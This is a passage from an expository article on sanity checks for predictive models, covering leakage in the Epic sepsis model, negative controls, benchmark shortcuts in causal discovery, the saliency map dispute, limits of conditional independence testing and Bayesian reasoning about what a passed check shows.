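An input with a correct timestamp can still reflect someone else's knowledge of the outcome. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, may order a blood lactate test, cultures or antibiotics. A model that uses those orders as inputs can then raise its risk score only because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

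To test for this, evaluators find the first such order for each patient, discard all later predictions and recalculate the AUROC. A large fall suggests that much of the accuracy came from clinicians' reactions, while a small one suggests that the model could already rank patients by risk before anyone acted.

The best-known case is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's inputs included antibiotics. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) summarise the early evaluations in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A 2021 study found an AUROC of 0.63. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before treatment.

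In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals adapt using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Dutta and colleagues evaluated it on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham. The table shows the AUROC for sepsis under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition.

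| Health system | Predictions discarded after | AUROC before exclusion | AUROC after exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | First order of any kind | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | First order of any kind | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | First order of any kind | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | First order of any kind | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mass General Brigham | Cultures or antibiotics | 0.89 | No decrease |
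| Mass General Brigham | First lactate order | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The results from the four systems are good evidence that the second version does more than repeat clinicians' suspicions. It also outperformed the first version at every site, before and after the exclusion.

The unchanged result at Mass General Brigham is weaker evidence. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order cultures and give antibiotics, and Dutta and colleagues date the start of sepsis from the earlier of the two. Their main analysis therefore already excluded most predictions made after those actions, so excluding them again could hardly change the result.

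The lactate result is harder to dismiss because a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 is large, although Dutta and colleagues write in their discussion that they found no significant degradation before clinicians recognised sepsis. The fall may not all be due to leakage. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, and it tends to be higher when a larger share of patients have the condition. This suggests that the exclusion also changed the mix of patients, perhaps by removing many who were easy to classify as healthy.

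The four systems in the other study were already using the model's alerts, and those alerts could have prompted some of the orders. An alert that leads to cultures and antibiotics can help a patient meet the definition of sepsis, making the prediction look right. Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with past rates after the model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians did not see the scores.

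The test can also miss leakage if the evaluators choose an event that happens too late. A worried nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure more often before a doctor orders anything, and the model could respond to the extra readings.

### Checking whether later events predict earlier ones

A *negative control* is a check in which the input cannot legitimately help, so any gain signals a fault. Reversing the order of events is one way to build this check, because a later event cannot cause an earlier one.

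Christopher Sims used this idea in *Money, Income, and Causality* (1972) to study whether the US money supply influences national income or the reverse. He regressed each series on past, present and future values of the other:

Y(t) = Σ b(k) X(t − k) + error

Negative values of k refer to the future. If Y does not influence X, future values of X should not help explain Y once past and present values of X are included, so b(k) should be zero for every negative k. Sims found that future money did not help explain current income, but future income did help explain current money. He concluded that money influenced income, with no sign of influence in the other direction.

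This test can give misleading results when people act on expectations. If a central bank expands the money supply because it expects income to rise, money grows before income does, even though the expected rise in income caused the expansion.

Jesse Rothstein applied a similar check to schools in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010). Some US school districts judge teachers with value-added models, which estimate each teacher's effect from the gains in pupils' test scores. Using data from North Carolina, Rothstein found that these models estimated large effects of fifth-grade teachers on their pupils' gains in fourth grade, before those teachers had taught them.

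This is probably because schools do not assign pupils to classes at random. If a teacher receives many pupils who did unusually well the year before, those pupils will probably gain less the next year, and the model may attribute the smaller gains to the teacher. But the check can also flag unbiased estimates of teachers' effects. If a school assigns pupils only by their past scores and the model fully adjusts for those scores, future teachers will still "predict" past gains.

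The placebo test on sentiment and share returns worked in the same way. In forecasting, a positive result shows that the input responds to the target or shares a cause with it, so a same-day correlation is poor evidence that the input leads the target. A positive result does not prove that a particular forecast used later data.

### How large different leaks are

A modeller with limited time might look for the most damaging leaks first. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured several kinds by comparing a correct procedure with one containing a deliberate fault on each of 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The table gives the average increase in AUROC from each fault.

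| Fault | Increase in AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling or similar preparation with test data included | No more than 0.005 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Copying test cases into the training data (10% duplication) | 0.013–0.026 |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, test data included | 0.021 |
| Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
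| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.016–0.045 |

The range for random seeds comes from two different experiments. The increase from random seeds almost disappears in datasets of 5,000 rows or more. The increase from picking a configuration stays near 0.04, but Roth estimates that at 10,000 rows about 90% of it reflects real differences between the models.

None of the faults in the table involves time. Roth tested time separately by comparing random splits with splits in which the training set held only earlier rows. Those training sets were smaller, so he corrected for size using shuffled rows in splits of the same sizes. On the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, random splits raised the AUROC by 0.023 on average, but only 57% of the datasets showed an increase. One of the largest increases, for credit card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on the full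 data.

This experiment measures the effect of training on later rows, but not the effect of a column that contains later information. Such a column inflates the score under either kind of split. Roth acknowledges that his design cannot detect look-ahead features and that they could cause much larger increases. Lê and colleagues produced an increase of 0.25 with later course records, more than ten times Roth's average increase for time.

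## Does passing a sanity check show that the model is valid?

Suppose a model passes a positive control, so its forecasts improve when it receives a covariate that helps predict the target by construction. The modeller would like to conclude that the model is valid, meaning that it will make similarly good use of covariates in a particular job. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The model did well on inputs known to be related to the target.
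2. It could do so only by using that relation.
3. The relation in the check is of the kind that the job requires.
4. The inputs will be available in the job on the same terms as in the check.

Even if all four premises are true, the relation between the inputs and the target could change later, so the conclusion is never certain. But most doubts about a particular check are about one of them.

### What counts as doing well

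A model that responds to its input can seem successful until someone compares its results with the right baseline. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models' answers depended on the question in all 21 test conditions. In eight of those conditions, however, the quantity of interest was statistically indistinguishable from what random answering would produce.

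*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents that analyse a dataset and answer a research question about it. The agents reliably answered "yes" for six of 11 datasets, but for one of those six, their answers were too similar to the ones they gave on noise.

This objection is easiest to answer when the modeller has generated the data. The modeller then knows the error without the covariate and the best achievable error, and can add a negative control in which the covariate is noise.

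### Shortcuts in simulated data

A model may do well on planted data by exploiting something other than the intended relation. The best-documented case comes from causal discovery, in which algorithms try to infer from data which variables cause which. The true causes are rarely known in real data, so researchers mostly test these algorithms on simulated data.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the variances in such simulations often reveal the causal order. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of causes and effects without loops.) Suppose A causes B through the rule B = wA + N, where N is independent noise. Then

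Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(N)

If A and N both have a variance of 1 and w is 1.5, B has a variance of 3.25. Someone who guesses that the variable with the smaller variance is the cause will be right. This guess always works when w is above 1 or below −1. Benchmarks commonly draw the size of w evenly from 0.5 to 2, so it is above 1 in two-thirds of cases. Variance also tends to accumulate along longer chains of causes.

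Reisach and colleagues measured this pattern with *varsortability*, the share of causal paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. A value of 0.5 means the variances contain no information about the causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations but 0.57 in a real dataset on protein signalling.

They then wrote a deliberately simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It performed as well as two prominent methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM performed far worse. In practice, a variable's variance can depend on an arbitrary choice of units, such as metres or yards.

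*Sortability of Time Series Data* (Lohse and Wahl, 2024) summarises an objection by Ng and co-authors that NOTEARS should not have been expected to work on rescaled data, because it assumes that all the noise terms have equal variance and rescaling breaks that assumption. Ng and co-authors also gave examples in which NOTEARS does badly despite high varsortability. The drop in performance after rescaling therefore does not prove that NOTEARS had only been sorting variances. But the simple baseline still shows that sorting and regression were enough to score highly on these benchmarks.

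Forecasting checks can contain similar shortcuts. Suppose a modeller inserts a spike in X every 50 periods and makes the target rise eight periods after each spike. The rises also come every 50 periods, so a model can predict them from the target's own past. Running the model without X would reveal the shortcut, and spacing the spikes at random would prevent it.

### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

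Rescaling the finished data removes the differences in variance but leaves other patterns. Take a chain of four variables in which each one equals the previous one plus independent noise, and let the first variable and every noise term have a variance of 1. The variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours are

- first and second: √(1/2) ≈ 0.71
- second and third: √(2/3) ≈ 0.82
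- third and fourth: √(3/4) ≈ 0.87

Rescaling does not change correlations, so their increase still indicates the direction of the chain. Reisach and colleagues used a similar rule to orient chains more accurately than chance.

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a more general pattern that remains after rescaling. In many simulations, variables later in the causal order are easier to predict from all the other variables, as measured by R². The protein data also had this pattern, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral.

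*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes rescaling each variable during the simulation, before generating the next. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025) write in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* that this removes the variance pattern and greatly weakens the R² pattern in sparse graphs, but reverses the R² pattern in denser graphs. They propose another way of drawing the coefficients and extend it to time series.

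Researchers also disagree about whether the variance pattern is an artefact. Herman and colleagues call it nonphysical, but Lohse and Wahl found strong patterns in two real sets of time series with known causes. In river flows, variances tended to fall along the causal order (varsortability near 0). In data from a laboratory apparatus called the Causal Chamber, they tended to rise (varsortability near 1). The scale of real data may therefore contain causal information, but a method that always expects variances to rise would go wrong on the river data.

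Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that removing one artefact introduces another. Weichwald also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They demonstrate this by comparing two algorithms, FLOP and DirectLiNGAM. FLOP cannot determine the direction of some causal links, so they chose those directions at random. FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM on commonly used random graphs, which contain few such links, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. But DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables, where FLOP cannot determine any of the directions.

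Kugler and colleagues conjecture that no choice of benchmark can avoid this. A modeller can still test each suspected shortcut with a baseline that uses only that shortcut. If the baseline fails and the model passes, that shortcut does not explain the result, though an unsuspected one still might.

### Relations that differ from those in use

A model may really use the planted relation and still fail on the one that matters in its job. The conflicting results for Chronos-2 on leading covariates probably arose partly because the two tests used different lags. Persistence matters as well. Choi and colleagues gave five models the exact history of a hidden series that influenced the target. When the correlation between the hidden series' successive values was 0.9 or more, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 gained the most. When it was 0.6, TimesFM-3 still captured part of the possible gain, but Chronos-2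 gained almost nothing. (The possible gain was also smaller.)

The best reply is to vary the lag, persistence, noise and length of history over a range that includes the conditions in which the model will be used. If the model passes throughout that range, the check is much better evidence that it is valid. But the modeller still has to judge which features of those conditions matter, and that judgement can change the conclusion.

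### The dispute over saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Usually nobody knows the correct map, so in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that does not require it. They compared a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same network with random weights. If the two are alike, the method does not seem to depend on what the network learned. They also compared maps for networks trained on correct labels with maps for networks trained on shuffled labels.

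Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of images could explain this failure. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A good map for the trained network highlights that digit, but a map for the random network might too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network.

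They designed tasks in which a trained network needs only part of the image. In one task, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients now passed the sanity check.

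These results rest largely on visual inspection of example maps and do not establish that guided backpropagation is a good method, but they show that its earlier failure did not prove that it ignores the network on every task. A model can likewise fail a forecasting check even though it uses the input being tested. If X is a copy of an index that barely moves from day to day, a model that uses X and one that ignores it will make nearly identical forecasts.

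A sanity check can also be too easy to pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of random noise score very well under a common similarity measure, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also pointed out that randomising only a network's upper layers leaves the features from its lower layers intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. In a different test, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients.

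*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified tests, one to reduce the influence of noise and the other to avoid biased measures of similarity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the original checks necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they object to ranking or discarding methods based on these checks alone.

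### Why no test covers every relation

To avoid choosing a relation, a modeller might test whether X's past in the real data helps predict Y beyond what Y's own past provides. If a reliable test found that it does, a model that gained nothing from X would be missing useful information. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no such test can work without further assumptions.

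Their theorem concerns *conditional independence*. In a forecasting problem, let Z be the target's past. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if X adds no information about Y once Z is known. Predictive dependence means that X and Y are not conditionally independent given Z.

A test at the 5% level should report dependence in at most 5% of cases where there is none. By the theorem, a test that meets this limit for every continuous distribution without dependence also reports real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the form of the dependence or the sample size. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

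Suppose, for example, that the distant decimal places of Z contain a coded copy of X. Someone who knows the code can read X from Z, so X adds no information beyond Z. Without the code, the data look just like data in which X does add information. A test that must avoid false alarms for every possible code can therefore hardly ever detect dependence.

The theorem shows that no general test of predictive dependence can both control false alarms and have any real ability to detect dependence. It does not rule out tests that assume something about the data, for instance that relations are smooth. It also does not apply if Z takes only a few values, because the modeller can then test for dependence separately within each value, or if the modeller knows the distribution of X given Z, as in a simulation.

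Shah and Peters assume independent samples, but successive periods of one series are usually dependent. Their theorem still applies to a fully general test, because such a test would also have to work on many unrelated series that each supply one independent sample.

They also propose a practical test, the generalised covariance measure. It has three steps:

1. Predict X from Z with any suitable regression method, and keep the errors.
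2. Predict Y from Z in the same way, and keep the errors.
3. Test whether the two sets of errors are correlated.

The test controls false alarms in large samples if the regressions are accurate enough. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. Modellers have more experience judging regressions than whole distributions. But the test can miss dependence that leaves the regression errors uncorrelated, as in the earlier example where two coin flips together determine the target but neither is correlated with it.

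### Inputs that arrive on different terms

The check may supply clean, final values, while the job supplies estimates or late figures. How much this change harms the forecast depends on the history the model was given. In the earlier test of inputs that became unreliable, Chronos-2's error rose greatly when unrelated future values followed a clean history. When Choi and colleagues supplied the same future values after an equally unrelated history, the error was 0.800, almost the same as without the covariate (0.802). The model had apparently learned from the clean history to rely on the covariate.

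Predicted inputs can also make a model overconfident, as in the wind-turbine test. They did so with electricity load and shop sales too, where the 80% prediction intervals of all five models contained the outcome less often. For Chronos-2's forecasts of shop sales from customer numbers, the share of outcomes inside the interval fell from 76.5% to 37.4%.

A modeller can answer this objection by rerunning the model on the inputs exactly as they stood at each forecast origin, including their errors and delays. An unremarkable score does not rule out leakage, because some leaks lower accuracy.

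### How far a pass should change one's mind

A pass can be useful evidence even when some premises remain uncertain. Its value depends on how much more often sound models pass than unsound ones. If p is the probability that the model is sound before the check, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

P(sound | pass) = p × P(pass | sound) / [p × P(pass | sound) + (1 − p) × P(pass | unsound)]

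The figures in this table are illustrative and start from even odds, so p is 50%.

| | Weak check | Strong check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound models that pass | 99% | 90% |
| Unsound models that pass | 95% | 10% |
| Probability of being sound after a pass | 51% | 90% |
| Probability of being sound after a failure | 17% | 10% |

Almost all models pass the weak check, whether or not they are sound, so a pass hardly changes the odds that a model is sound. Raising that probability to 90% would take 54 independent passes. Repeated checks are rarely independent, because a shortcut that lets a model pass one will often let it pass the next. The probability after a pass also depends on the share of models that are sound to begin with. If only 10% are, passing the strong check raises the probability to 50%.

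A modeller can estimate how often unsound models pass the check by running it on models with a known fault. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar comparison for methods that analyse a network's internal workings. Researchers apply the method to both the trained network and a network with random weights, and check whether the results clearly differ. For linear probes and similar tools, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries.

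The tests by Choi and colleagues give a rough example for forecasting. Here, a model counts as sound if it captures at least half of the possible gain when X leads by four periods and the model also receives X's future values. Only Chronos-2 meets this standard. At lag 0, Chronos-2 and three of the four other models came close to the best achievable error. If these rates held generally, passing at lag 0 would raise the chance that a model is sound from 50% to only 57%, though five models are far too few for a reliable estimate.

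### What a failure can refute

The best argument for sanity checks is that they can rule out a model with little effort. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a method's output does not change in their tests when it should, one can safely reject the method for tasks that depend on that change. A modeller can run a lagged-copy test before spending months on a live trial.

The weak check in the table is useful because failing it lowers the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 17%, although only 3% of models fail. A check that no model could fail would provide no information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a check on an explanation of a language model must be able to refute that explanation.

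However, a model may fail a sanity check for a reason other than the one the modeller had in mind. Forecasting models that did not react to text stating the target's future values may have failed because of how they encoded numbers. Sridhar and colleagues therefore treat a reaction to that text as a necessary condition only for a model that both responds to text and can read numbers in it. If a model does not react, it lacks at least one of these abilities, but the check does not show which.

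Such faults make a failure weaker evidence that the model is unsound. Suppose, again for illustration, that encoding problems raise the share of sound models that fail the strong check from 10% to 40%. The chance that a failing model is sound would then rise from 10% to 31%.

Some further tests can narrow down the cause:

- Supply a same-time copy of the target to test the input channel.
- Fit a reference model to the encoded input instead of the original values. If the reference model also fails, the encoding may have lost the information.
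- Supply the same information in another form, such as a number in its own column instead of in a sentence.
- Lengthen the history or strengthen the relation. If the model then passes, it may simply have had too little evidence.

If the failure persists, it is evidence that the model does not use that relation under those conditions. The model may still suit a task that depends on a different relation or only on the target's past.

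### Reporting a check

Kugler and colleagues recommend presenting the choices behind a benchmark as assumptions that a practitioner can accept or contest, and reporting where methods fail as well as where they succeed. For a check of whether a forecasting model uses its covariates, a useful report would state:

- **The job.** Give the forecast origin, the horizon and the time at which each input becomes available.
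- **The planted relation.** Give the rule, lag, strength, noise and length of history, and explain how closely they match the job.
- **The input format.** Describe any scaling or encoding, and specify whether the model received future values.
- **The errors.** Report the error with and without the covariate, the reference model's error and, if known, the best achievable error.
- **The controls.** Include results with an uninformative covariate and with baselines that exploit suspected shortcuts. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, for example, recommends reporting its own sorting baseline in causal discovery benchmarks.
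- **The criterion for failure.** Set it before running the check.
- **Every setting tried.** A single setting can be unrepresentative. In the audit by Sridhar and colleagues, the apparent benefit of the text component in TaTS ranged from 1.2% to 15.0%, depending on the numerical model.
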